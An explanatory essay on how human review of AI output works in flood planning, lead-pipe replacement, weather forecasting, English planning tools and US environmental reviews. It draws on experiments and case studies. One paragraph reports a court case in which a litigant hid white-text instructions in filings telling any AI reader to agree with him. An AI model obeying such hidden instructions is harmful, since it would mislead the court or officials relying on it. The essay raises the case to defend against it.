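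One of the experiments used equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with AI 90%. So people corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors about birds, but rejected at least four of every 73 correct AI answers about hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain the pattern, but their review didn't test this hypothesis.

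Comparing the combination with the better performer is also a stricter test than a city faces, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores. A city that buys a new flood model may not know whether the model or its engineers will be more accurate. Across the hotel and bird tasks, always following the AI would have been right 73% of the time, and always relying on people 68%. Using both averaged almost 80%, even though the combination was less accurate than the AI alone on hotel reviews. The two tasks appear in the review because they contrast, so the average is only an illustration, but it shows how combining AI and people can protect against relying on the less accurate one.

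A follow-up study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same in experiments with newer, generative AI systems, almost none of which were in the earlier review. This time AI agents searched for the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, people or AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and warn that the agents may have missed studies or extracted statistics incorrectly.

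In both reviews, more than nine-tenths of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular control room. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a reviewer will normally improve on the accuracy of a good system. Reviewers may reduce harm even when they don't improve accuracy, because 58 errors can do less harm than 50 if the reviewer has caught the most harmful ones.

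### How closely the experiments resemble infrastructure work

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as Dublin's flood staff and UNEP's methane analysts do. The tasks included classifying satellite images, which is close to checking a suspected methane leak, and looking for a torn ligament on a scan, which is something like looking for a crack in culvert footage.

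The participants and conditions are often less similar to those in infrastructure work. Some experiments used students or crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks). The 2026 review found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so their results may understate how much AI can help professionals. In the hotel and bird tasks, the AI was wrong 27% of the time. An engineer whose system is wrong once in a thousand outputs has far fewer chances to learn its weaknesses, but she may be able to check an output by phoning a pumping station or sending someone to look. The 2026 review also excluded simple predictive models, so it may not cover some of the scoring tools that cities use to rank their assets.

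Choosing where to build a sea wall has little in common with any of these tasks. A committee spends months on the decision and argues about whose losses matter most, and an experimenter would have no correct answer for scoring its choice. Drafting a climate plan is closer to the tasks in which people created something, though a well-written plan could still put the flood defences in the wrong place. For creation tasks, the 2024 review found an average gain of 0.19 over the better performer, too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

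### Lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion. Lead leached from service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water mains. The city had to replace the hazardous lines, which were made of lead or galvanised steel, but it didn't know where they were. Its records, which included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, were often incomplete or wrong.

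In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe a model they built to estimate the chance of a hazardous line at each home from property data, water tests, old records and the results of earlier digs. Given one home with a hazardous line and one without, the model scored the first higher about 92% of the time.

Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews mostly followed the model through 2017, but AECOM, an engineering firm that took over the programme, stopped using the model in 2018. The city resumed using it in spring 2019 under an agreement with campaigners who had sued. *MLive*, a local news report reposted by BlueConduit, the company behind the model, gives the results after the city resumed using it. The hit rate is the share of digs that found a hazardous line.

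| Period | How the city chose where to dig | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2017 | Mostly by the model | 70% (6,228 of 8,833) |
| 2018, to mid-December | Without the model | 15% (1,567 of 10,531) |
| 2019, after the model's return | By the model | 64% |
| 2019, after the model's return | Homes that the model rated as unlikely to have hazardous lines | 3% |

The drop in the hit rate in 2018 was expensive. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. Including the wasted digs, each replacement therefore costs about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%.

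A shortage of remaining lead probably doesn't explain the low hit rate, although there was less lead than people expected. Abernethy and his colleagues estimated in 2016 that at least 20,600 lines needed replacing. By the time crews inspected the last line in July 2026, they had replaced or cut off only about 13,000, or 41% of the addresses they dug, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026). If the city's counts are comparable, a little under 30% of the addresses still unchecked at the start of 2018 had hazardous lines, so crews digging at random would have found about twice as many as they did. A shortage also can't explain why the hit rate recovered to 64% the next year.

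Politics explains more of the fall in the hit rate. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every ward and dig at every house on the blocks they chose, because residents complained when a neighbour's pipes were checked and theirs were not. Spreading the work evenly should have lowered the hit rate towards that of random digging, but crews did not spread it evenly. From January to August 2018, they made 1,220 digs in the Second Ward and found hazardous lines in 4% of them. They made only 163 in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found hazardous lines in 96%.

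A poor handover also contributed. AECOM signed its contract on 28 December 2017, after the previous team had left. Its project manager said all he had from the model was a map. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, said his team had offered a score for every address and that he had sent five emails and got no reply.

Flint is therefore only partly a case of human judgement overriding AI. Nobody examined the model's predictions and concluded that they were wrong. The mayor had a different aim, certainty for every household, and the contractor may not have had the scores. If the city had announced that it would find the lead more slowly in order to treat the wards alike, the low hit rate would have been a consequence of that policy. But Route Fifty quotes a lawyer for the campaigners as saying that the city could not explain how it was choosing where to dig.

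The 2018 digs also tested the model, because most were in places it would not have selected. Webb and colleagues, who built the model and so are not independent, compared its earlier predictions with the results. In the five precincts with the most digs, the predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines, but crews found about 130. In one precinct where the model predicted an 84% hit rate, all 58 digs found a hazardous line. The model thus ranked neighbourhoods well but overestimated the risk in the safer ones.

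The hit rate at low-rated homes was 3%, so if Flint had used the model to decide which homes never to check, it would have left some families with lead pipes and told them they were safe. The city eventually checked nearly every line, so the model mainly affected how long people with lead pipes had to wait.

### Forecasters who edit automated forecasts

For decades, weather services have compared their forecasters with their software. Most of that software uses physics-based models with statistical corrections, not AI, but a forecaster who edits its output does much the same job as someone reviewing AI output.

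*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined rain forecasts from an American national centre. It used the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. For an inch or more of rain on the first day of the forecast, human forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than ECMWF's model from 2008 to 2012. Part of that advantage may have come from newer observations, since the models' forecasts were three to seven hours older. The forecasters did no better than an automated blend of many forecasts, corrected for known biases, that came out an hour before theirs.

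*The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology began comparing automated forecasts with the versions its forecasters had edited. In the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season, forecasters were making temperature forecasts less accurate by changing them, and they didn't know it because they had no access to the results. Once they saw the figures, they mostly left the automated temperatures alone. In later seasons, short-range forecasts improved so much that a three-day forecast was better than a two-day forecast had been.

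Forecasters across Australia still adjusted temperature forecasts in extreme heat, where they believed their edits helped, and during the "Black Summer" of 2019–20 they did. The average error over all temperatures differed little between edited and automated forecasts, but forecasters added about a day of skill at short range on a score that concentrated on the hottest 3% of the range at each weather station. These are the forecasts for which M in the break-even condition is largest. The comparison was with the Bureau's own automated system, so it doesn't show whether forecasters would also improve on the AI ensembles that have since done well on record heat.

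British forecasters used a model to predict solar flares, which can disrupt radio and power systems. The model tended to give probabilities that were too high, and the forecasters tended to lower them. *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017) found that the edited forecasts were more accurate than the model's, though on some measures only slightly.

In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead and did about as well on storm strength, according to the centre's own assessment, reported in The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*. Forecasters could use the model during the season, so this resembles the laboratory finding that people with AI often do slightly worse than a good AI system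 alone. The official forecast still came second for storm tracks, ahead of the corrected blend of physics-based models that forecasters had relied on most, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

The National Weather Service, the centre's parent agency, nevertheless published an interview that urged people to follow the official forecast because it is more skilful than any single model over many storms. Both claims can be true, because the 2025 season had only 13 tropical storms and five hurricanes (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026), and nobody knows in June which model will have done best by November. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model and the official forecast predicted storm strength about equally well, but a corrected blend of models beat both (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model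 that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

### How people lose skill when they only monitor

These forecasters work with the weather every day, but someone who only watches a system can lose track of what is happening within a single shift. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which mainly argues that the phrase "human in the loop" gives false assurance, cites older research on aircraft and other complex machines. When automation takes over monitoring or control, information flows to the machine instead of the person. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the poor "out-of-the-loop" performance that results. For example, an operator who takes over a pumping station from software at two in the morning has to discover that one pump is slow to start and that the river is rising faster than usual before she can act safely. If she had run the station by hand all evening,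 she would already know both.

Reviewers' skill can also fade over years through lack of practice. Bauer writes that the ability to oversee an AI system declines precisely when the system is good, though he assumes this and did not measure it. It is plausible because a good system gives reviewers few errors to practise on. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who checks 4,000 a year will encounter about four errors. If she catches 40% of them, she will notice one or two and may never hear about the rest. If her catch rate then fell to 20%, her review in the earlier example with 50 errors would be worth having only if a missed error did nearly three times as much harm as a wrong override, up from 1.4 times.

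Most experiments are a poor guide to how working with AI affects people's skills in the longer term, and Vaccaro and colleagues say in their 2026 review that their estimates do not establish this effect. A reviewer who performs well in a one-hour experiment may perform differently after ten years in a control room.

Automation can also remove the work through which people learned to correct it. Forecasters at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology used to improve the automated wind forecasts for high mountain peaks. The Bureau interviewed them about their technique and built it into the software, which then produced better forecasts than they did for five to seven days ahead. Loveday and colleagues present this as a success because it made forecasts more accurate and gave forecasters time for other work. They report no loss of skill. But the Bureau could copy the technique only because people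 had spent years adjusting those forecasts by hand, and forecasters who start now will have less reason to learn how.

### Where review has improved results

Human review has helped most clearly when reviewers knew of a specific error in the software's output. In south-western Australia, automated wind forecasts were too low because some of the weather stations used to calibrate them measured wind at non-standard heights. Forecasters found the bias in the verification results and corrected for it systematically. In winter 2023, their changes added one to two days of skill to short-range forecasts. Improvements in weather models have historically taken about a decade to add one day of skill.

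In Flint, the model's developers realised that its data came mainly from crews who were looking for lead, which would make lead seem more common than it was. They asked for cheaper test digs with water jets across the city and fed the results back into the model. This improved its predictions, although in 2018 it still overpredicted lead in the safest precincts.

People also need to find out whether their changes worked. The Northern Territory forecasters stopped making harmful edits only after they saw the results. Elsewhere in Australia, forecasters used past results to correct probabilities of rain that were too low, which improved skill by the equivalent of half a day to a day of lead time. Without a record of results, it is hard to tell whether a confident forecaster is improving the forecast or making it worse.

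Dividing the work between people and AI is another promising approach. In the 2026 review, the two together did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is a correlation. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Flint's programme divided the work in much this way when it used the model. The crew used the model's predictions to help decide where to dig, then looked at the pipe. A wrong prediction therefore cost $3,000 and left a hole in someone's lawn, and the result could be used to improve the next prediction.

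Many of these gains came from finding an error that the software made repeatedly rather than from judging each output separately. That approach suits rain forecasts and pipe inspections, where results arrive quickly and in large numbers. A council choosing a sea wall will not get such feedback in time, but its members can still improve on the software's recommendation if they know facts about the site that are missing from the software's data, such as which drains fail in heavy rain or which road an ambulance has to use.

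## How to structure human review in a planning tool

Council members who know which drains fail can improve a flood plan only if they get to comment while it can still change. By the time software presents a ranked list, people or programs have already decided what the plan is for, which records to trust and which schemes to leave out. So review has to start well before the ranking. The table shows one way to divide the work on a city's flood plan.

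| Stage | What AI may do | What people must decide | What the city records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Summarise earlier plans and residents' comments | The plan's aims, its budget and how to weigh lives, homes, money and habitat | The weights, who set them and when |
| Data | Digitise old records, spot gaps and contradictions | Whether the data are good enough, and which places they leave out | Sources, dates, known gaps and corrections |
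| Generating options | Draft possible schemes and estimate their costs | What to add, including schemes that involve no construction | Every option and who proposed it |
| Screening | Apply the exclusion rules | The rules themselves, and which excluded schemes to restore | Every excluded scheme and the rule that excluded it |
| Ranking | Score the schemes and show how the order changes with other weights | Whether the differences in score mean anything | Scores, margins of error and engineers' own earlier ratings |
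| Choice | Draft the report to the council | Which schemes to fund | Reasons, dissent and the exact version approved |
| Monitoring | Compare predictions with results | When to reopen the plan | Floods and near misses at funded and rejected sites |

With these records, someone who wasn't there can work out whether anything besides the AI output could have changed the result.

### Setting the weights and hearing from residents

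A council should choose its weights before it sees any scores. Otherwise, members who learn that their ward ranks 35th can argue for whatever weights would move it to 29th. If the council never discusses the weights, it will get the developer's defaults. Members can test a set of weights on a few imaginary districts, perhaps one with expensive homes and one with many elderly residents, and see whether they would defend the resulting order in public.

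AI can help at this stage by summarising what residents have said. England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) has piloted software that sorts responses to consultations on local plans. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) tells councils to treat the output as a "very good first draft" that planning officers still have to check. Some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by only a few, so the teams had to adjust the model's settings.

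It is useful to know how many people raised an issue, but the count doesn't show how good their point was. Writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, Haycock (2026) observes in *AI In Planning Casework* that a hundred poor arguments carry little weight in planning, whereas one good point can affect the decision. Haycock adds that AI has made it easier to submit nearly the same letter many times. A summary organised by how many people raised each issue could bury the one letter reporting that a culvert backs up at every high tide. Since September 2026 the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examines major infrastructure proposals, has required councils and applicants who summarise responses with AI to provide the originals as well. An inspector can then find the culvert letter if she reads beyond the summary.

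### Checking data where the software is weak

Extract is an AI tool that turns scanned planning documents into digital maps and records. Users check and correct everything it produces before they export it, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026). The tool covers conservation areas, tree preservation orders and Article 4 directions, which remove some rights to build without planning permission. Every council in England has had free access to it since June 2026.

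The government's Incubator for AI, which helped to build Extract, tested it on 413 documents already digitised by hand. For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, the testers called a draft good if its boundary overlapped with the hand-drawn one by at least 80%. *Extract evaluation* estimates that about two-thirds of drafts will need only minor edits and concludes that the tool is unsuitable as an automated solution. Extract should produce good boundaries for 81% to 89% of conservation areas but only 40% to 58% of Article 4 directions, which tend to be older and often cover land with few landmarks.

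Extract was better than people at some of the work. It recorded the correct date on which a tree order was made in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the manual records, mostly because people had left the field empty. An officer would therefore do better to glance at the dates and spend her time checking whether old rural maps are in the right place. A city could plan its review of a flood tool similarly, by testing the tool on sites it knows well and then focusing on the kinds of site where the tool did badly.

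The testers also ran Extract three times on each document. It produced a good draft every time for 64% of documents, a poor one every time for 22%, and a mixture for the other 14%. Since a draft takes about two minutes, a tool could make several drafts and warn the user when they differ. That would catch some unreliable drafts, but not a map that the software puts in the same wrong place each time.

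Warnings also have to change what people do. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence did not, on average, significantly change how well they performed with it. A city could instead attach an action to each warning, such as a compulsory site visit when repeated runs disagree. The city also needs a separate warning for unfamiliar conditions, because a model can be wrong about them without any sign of uncertainty in its output, as the FourCastNet experiment with missing storms showed. A simple version would compare each site's elevation, soil and drainage with the range in the training data and send any site outside it to an engineer. This check would miss sites where each value is within range but the combination is unusual.

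Mistakes in the data can carry over into other tools. Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, written for councils testing an early version of Extract, describes the tool as exempt from the government's algorithmic transparency record because it does not assist or automate decisions that affect the public. That is fair for a draft map on its own, but MHCLG expects the resulting data to speed up officers' decisions and support the next generation of AI planning tools. A misplaced boundary could then affect a decision through a second tool, whose user has no particular reason to open the original scan. If each boundary carries a link to its source and the name of the person who checked it, that user can at least trace it.

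### Keeping rejected options within reach

Screening can remove a good scheme without anyone noticing, so a tool should keep every excluded scheme, show the rule that excluded it, and let any council member restore it for discussion. A public map of the exclusions would be more useful than a file of 370 rejected sites that nobody opens, because residents could look up their own street and see, for example, that the tool dropped it for having no recorded floods when they have photographs of three.

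People should also be able to add schemes that the software did not generate. A tool trained on past construction projects may suggest many kinds of flood wall but never suggest clearing a drain more often or buying out the few houses that flood every winter.

In Flint's search for lead pipes, test digs across the city improved the model's predictions, which is some field evidence for looking beyond what a model selects.

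### Judging a site before seeing its rank

An engineer who knows that a site ranks third may look for reasons to justify that rank, which is one way automation bias can enter a review. The tool can withhold the rank until she has rated the site high, medium or low and written a sentence explaining why.

Her rating is then independent of the tool's, and the city also learns how she responds to the tool. Suppose her ratings differ from the tool's at 12 sites, and she changes all 12 to match after she sees the ranking. Either the tool used information she didn't have or she deferred to it. A second engineer could visit a few of the 12 sites to find out which.

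However, forming a judgement on every site takes time, and few people will do it properly for hundreds. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the system. The researchers recorded participants' opinions of each approach, not how many errors they caught with it, so the study only weakly supports concentrating on borderline cases.

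An engineer's judgement made before seeing the AI output also adds little if it relies on the same data as the model. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, by the British public-sector practitioner Karl Hopkins, describes how independent evidence helped in *Arbuckle v Tanner*. Someone filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained a separate transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. They would have learned less by rereading the false transcript. For a flood scheme, the separate evidence might be a site visit, a pumping station's maintenance log or a call to the crew that clears the drains.

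Reviewers can also have less information than the software. Hopkins describes another case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid instructions in court filings, in tiny white text, for any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. A developer could try the same thing in a flood-risk assessment, and an officer reading the printed page would see nothing odd. A tool can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer the text it extracted from the document.

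### The power to refuse, and reasons for accepting

Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective human review from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. A city can promise an engineer all four and still make it very hard for her to reject a site. If rejecting one site means that the city misses a grant deadline and loses the money for all 30, she will probably approve it.

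A reserve list solves part of that problem. If reviewers have already examined the sites just below the cut-off, the engineer can refuse the twelfth site and the city can spend the money on the thirty-first. The city then loses very little when she refuses a site, so a manager has less reason to pressure her. The city also needs to protect her hours, because if her queue doubles, she no longer has the time she needs to refuse a site, even though her job description has not changed.

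If reviewers have to give written reasons only when they override the software, accepting its output becomes the easier choice, particularly when they are tired or short of time. Requiring reasons for both decisions removes this imbalance, but it can produce many entries that read "agree with assessment". A better rule is that every reason must include at least one fact that did not come from the tool, such as "I visited on 12 March and the wall has a crack at its base". A paraphrase of the tool's summary would not be enough. An auditor can check a handful of such facts in an afternoon.

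### Approving one exact version

A careful review is wasted if the city then acts on a different version. Hopkins cites *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. By his account he had already caught the mistake, so more careful reading could not have prevented this.

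The same thing could happen to a flood plan. After the engineers have signed, someone might update the rainfall data or the vendor might change the model, and the site that was thirtieth could become thirty-fourth. Approval should therefore apply to one exact file. The software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the approved list. Almost any change to the list produces a different code, so the city's finance system can block funding for a list whose code doesn't match.

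The city has to keep the model's output as well as its version and input, because the same software can give different answers to the same input, as Extract did for about one document in seven. The evidence for this measure is a single court case rather than an experiment, but a city can test the mechanism in a minute by altering a file and trying to use it.

### Planting errors and checking results

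Hopkins also wants to know whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their usual working conditions. To test this, a colleague can plant a known error in the engineer's file, such as a site elevation two metres too high or a pumping station that closed last year, and note whether she finds it.

This gives the city an estimate of her catch rate, which it needs to judge whether her review does more good than harm. A few tests give only a rough estimate. If she finds eight of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. A small city would need to pool results over several years or with its neighbours. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones, since an engineer who spots a site in the middle of a lake might still miss a wrong pipe diameter. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list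 of the planted files and remove those files before the council votes.

Planting errors measures reviewers' vigilance and may also improve it by giving them something to find when real errors are rare. A city could test whether it improves vigilance by planting errors at different rates for different groups of reviewers and comparing how many real errors each group finds.

After construction, the sites that the city didn't protect are especially informative. If a new wall stays dry, it is hard to tell whether the model was right about the risk or the site was never in danger. An unprotected site that floods after receiving a low score is clear evidence of a problem. Severe floods are too rare to provide much of this evidence, so the city should also record blocked drains, pumps that ran all night and water that nearly reached a doorstep. The Northern Territory's forecasters stopped making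 harmful edits only when they saw how their edits had turned out, and flood engineers may need to see their own results too.

### Spending 100 hours on 400 sites

Suppose a tool ranks 400 possible flood-defence sites for a city that can afford 30, and the city's engineers have 100 hours for review. If they divide the time equally, each site gets 15 minutes, which is enough to read a summary and look at a map but not to visit the site.

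They could instead concentrate on the sites where the decision is closest:

| Sites | Number | Minutes per site | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's top 30 | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| The next 30 | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| A random sample of the remaining 340 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| All the others | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers spend as much time on the next 30 sites as on the top 30, because the next 30 are the realistic replacements and a small scoring error can move a site into or out of the top 30.

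The random sample is there to detect good sites that the tool has ranked far too low. Call a site wrongly rejected if a thorough study would have put it in the top 60. If 5% of the remaining 340 were wrongly rejected, there would be 17 of them, and a sample of 40 would include two on average. The chance that it includes at least one is roughly

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The exact figure is slightly higher, about 89%, because the engineers never draw the same site twice.

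An engineer may review a wrongly rejected site in the sample without recognising the error. If an engineer with 15 minutes recognises 40% of such sites, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 56%. If she recognises 20%, it falls to about a third. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 23 of the 340 sites were wrongly rejected and engineers recognised every one they saw, there would be a 5% chance of finding none.

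Which plan finds more errors depends on how much better a long review is than a short one. In a hypothetical case, an engineer catches 20% of ranking errors in 15 minutes and 70% in 90 minutes. If 17 sites are wrongly outside the top 60, 17 others are wrongly inside it. The equal plan would find about seven of these 34 errors, split evenly between the two groups. The concentrated plan would find about 12, but on average only 0.4 of them would be wrongly rejected sites, compared with 3.4 under the equal plan.

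The concentrated plan therefore checks more carefully what the city is about to fund, but it is less likely to catch individual neighbourhoods that the city is about to ignore. It makes up for this only if finding one error in the sample helps staff find others. Suppose an engineer finds that the tool scored a site too low because it treated a blocked culvert as open. Staff can search the 300 unread sites for the same culvert record in a few minutes. If the tool's errors have no common cause, the search will find nothing, and a city that cares most about neglected neighbourhoods might do better to give every site equal time.

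The council should decide beforehand what happens if the sample turns up an error. It might require a second sample of 40, which would take ten more hours, and a search for similar cases before any vote. Without such a rule, people who are keen to start building can easily dismiss a single bad result.

The engineers can also rate sites without seeing their ranks, within the same 100 hours. They would shuffle the 100 files and spend 15 minutes on each, which takes 25 hours. The tool would then reveal the ranks, and they would spend the remaining 75 hours on the top 60 sites, at 75 minutes each. They would visit sites during this second round.

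The city could use local knowledge by drawing 20 sites at random and choosing the other 20 from places where residents have reported flooding. The chosen sites would probably contain more errors, but the city couldn't use them to estimate how common errors are elsewhere, and the smaller random sample has only about a 65% chance of including a wrongly rejected site.

### PlanAssist and England's planning officers

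England is testing AI on much more routine decisions, such as whether someone may convert a loft. According to a government press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the prototype sorts householder applications, summarises them and gives planning officers an initial assessment. The government promised that a qualified officer would review and approve every assessment before any decision. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes the division of work in more detail. The software finds relevant policies and precedents and flags constraints, while the officer balances competing considerations, applies local knowledge and weighs the effect on people's homes.

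Google DeepMind, which is developing the tool with the government and the company Faculty, now calls it PlanAssist. OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo* reports that it will expand from three councils to 15 for a year of trials on real applications. The tool writes a report with references, and the officer can edit the report. The references help because she can open the policy and check whether the report describes it correctly. The initial assessment is riskier, because an officer who reads it first has to form her own view with an answer already in front of her. The tool could show the policies and constraints immediately and withhold its assessment until she has noted her own.

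Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report a reduction in assessment time of up to 58%. According to Google DeepMind, officers also approved more than 70% of the reports without changes. This could mean that most reports were good, that officers checked them lightly, or both. During the year of trials, councils could investigate this by planting test applications in which the report omits a tree preservation order and counting how many officers notice.

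Lighter checks may be reasonable for loft conversions, since a mistake usually affects one household and its neighbours. But England receives about 350,000 planning applications a year, nearly 70% of them from householders. If every council used the tool and one in 100 of its reports on householder applications contained a fault, about 2,400 applications a year would be affected.

MHCLG hopes to cut the average time for a householder application from eight weeks to four, and in the long term to process routine decisions almost instantly. It also promises that a human officer will always take part. Officers could still review applications carefully under the four-week target, because an application can spend much of its eight weeks waiting. An almost instant decision leaves an officer no time to read anything. To combine such decisions with human involvement, MHCLG would need officers to contribute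 earlier, by setting the limits within which the software may approve an application. Since 31 October 2026, officers have also decided simple cases without waiting for a planning committee, so no committee will catch what an officer misses in those cases.

The Planning Inspectorate asks people who submit AI-assisted evidence for appeals and major infrastructure cases to account for it. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* says the aim is to let inspectors understand where the material came from and how it was handled. Under the September 2026 requirements, as Haycock sets them out, a party must identify the paragraphs or images concerned, explain what it used AI for, describe its checks and accept responsibility for accuracy. Where several experts contributed to a document, each expert who used AI should make a separate declaration.

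Asking which checks people made is much better than asking whether a human was involved. But the new guidance no longer requires the statement to name the AI tool. If a widely used tool turns out to misread flood maps, an inspector will have no quick way to find the submissions that relied on it.

### Environmental reviews in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and their impact statements can have many sections. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) describes AI agents that the laboratory and OpenAI have tested for drafting those sections. The agents extract information from several documents and revise their drafts repeatedly. According to slides from the US Department of Energy, they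 save at most one to five hours per subsection, or about 15% of the time it takes to draft a section.

Official instructions on review can be quite general. The Interior Department has ordered its staff to keep a "human-in-the-loop" and retain oversight and accountability, according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. That human could be someone who traces every figure to its source or someone who reads only the first page. The firm advises businesses to make sure that agencies document and supervise their use of AI, since opponents of a project may use it as grounds for a challenge.

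The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't* offers a more practical test. Practitioners should not use an output unless they can explain how the tool generated it, verify its sources independently and defend it in a public record. On this basis the guidance accepts AI for formatting and for summarising large datasets with human review, but rejects using it to draft full NEPA sections, because people can't adequately review the result. The laboratory and OpenAI have been testing something close to full-section drafting.

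The disagreement is partly about which problems a reviewer can notice. Reviewers can check a draft's statements against the documents it cites, and this may be quick if the references are precise. But to notice a missing study, they would have to know the subject or do their own search, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save. AI drafting is therefore easier to defend when a specialist has already chosen the sources.

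The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* raises a related worry, that tools which rely on old documents may repeat the mistakes in them faster. It also objects to software that sorts and summarises public comments, because comments are one of the few ways residents and tribes can speak directly to decision-makers. The group campaigns on these issues and presents the first point as a possibility, not a finding. Human authors also copy from old impact statements, but an agency could reduce the risk by giving reviewers at least one source newer than the documents the tool used.

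### When checking takes longer than the work it replaces

Thorough review sometimes uses up the time that AI saves. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but produces output that takes an experienced colleague 15 minutes to check. Councils in MHCLG's consultation pilots also found work they might not have expected, and some needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the analysis until the output was usable.

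Extract saves time even when people review its drafts. When a draft is good, a user needs five to 20 minutes to check and correct it, and saves 60% to 80% of the time the job would take by hand. The evaluation assumes that poor drafts save no time, so if two-thirds of drafts save 70%, the average saving is about 47%. *Extract evaluation* estimates that a council with 600 documents would need 260 hours of work instead of 515. The estimate comes from a few users under test conditions, and the evaluators have low confidence in it.

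The saving is large because checking a boundary against a scan is much quicker than drawing it. The saving is far smaller for drafting an environmental review. If a tool cuts drafting time by at most 15%, a few extra hours spent looking for missing studies could use up all the time saved.

For high-stakes decisions, saving staff time is a poor measure of success. At $150 an hour, 100 hours of review costs $15,000, while the flood works may cost tens of millions. If the review moves even one wall to a better site, it has probably paid for itself many times over. United Nations University treats the mechanisms for catching errors as part of an AI system rather than overhead. A fair comparison with the old method would therefore include their cost from the start.

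Experienced staff may be the tighter constraint. Hopkins warns that safe use can come to depend on a few such people, and the safeguard weakens if they leave or have to cover too many systems, even though human review is still promised on paper. A city with one drainage engineer can't buy 100 more hours of her judgement at short notice. It could still use AI to digitise its drain records, which she can check quickly, and choose its 30 sites with its existing method.

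## Who answers for a decision made with AI

When a city's only drainage engineer signs a list of flood schemes that software has ranked, her signature may establish up to four things. The first is legal liability, which lets people harmed by a careless decision recover their losses. The second is a duty to explain the decision. The third is moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves praise or blame for the result. The fourth is democratic authority, which the decision has if voters elected the person who made it, or if someone answerable to voters gave her the power to make it.

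Fault, legal liability, the ability to explain a decision and the authority to make it often belong to different people. If a wall collapses because the engineer was careless, her employer will usually pay the damages. A consultant may give excellent reasons for protecting the harbour before the housing estate, but nobody elected him to choose between them. Councillors who vote for the priority list have that authority but may be unable to explain any of its scores. A rule that requires only a human signature may therefore secure one of the four without the others.

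### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and have enough control to change it.
2. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can predict.
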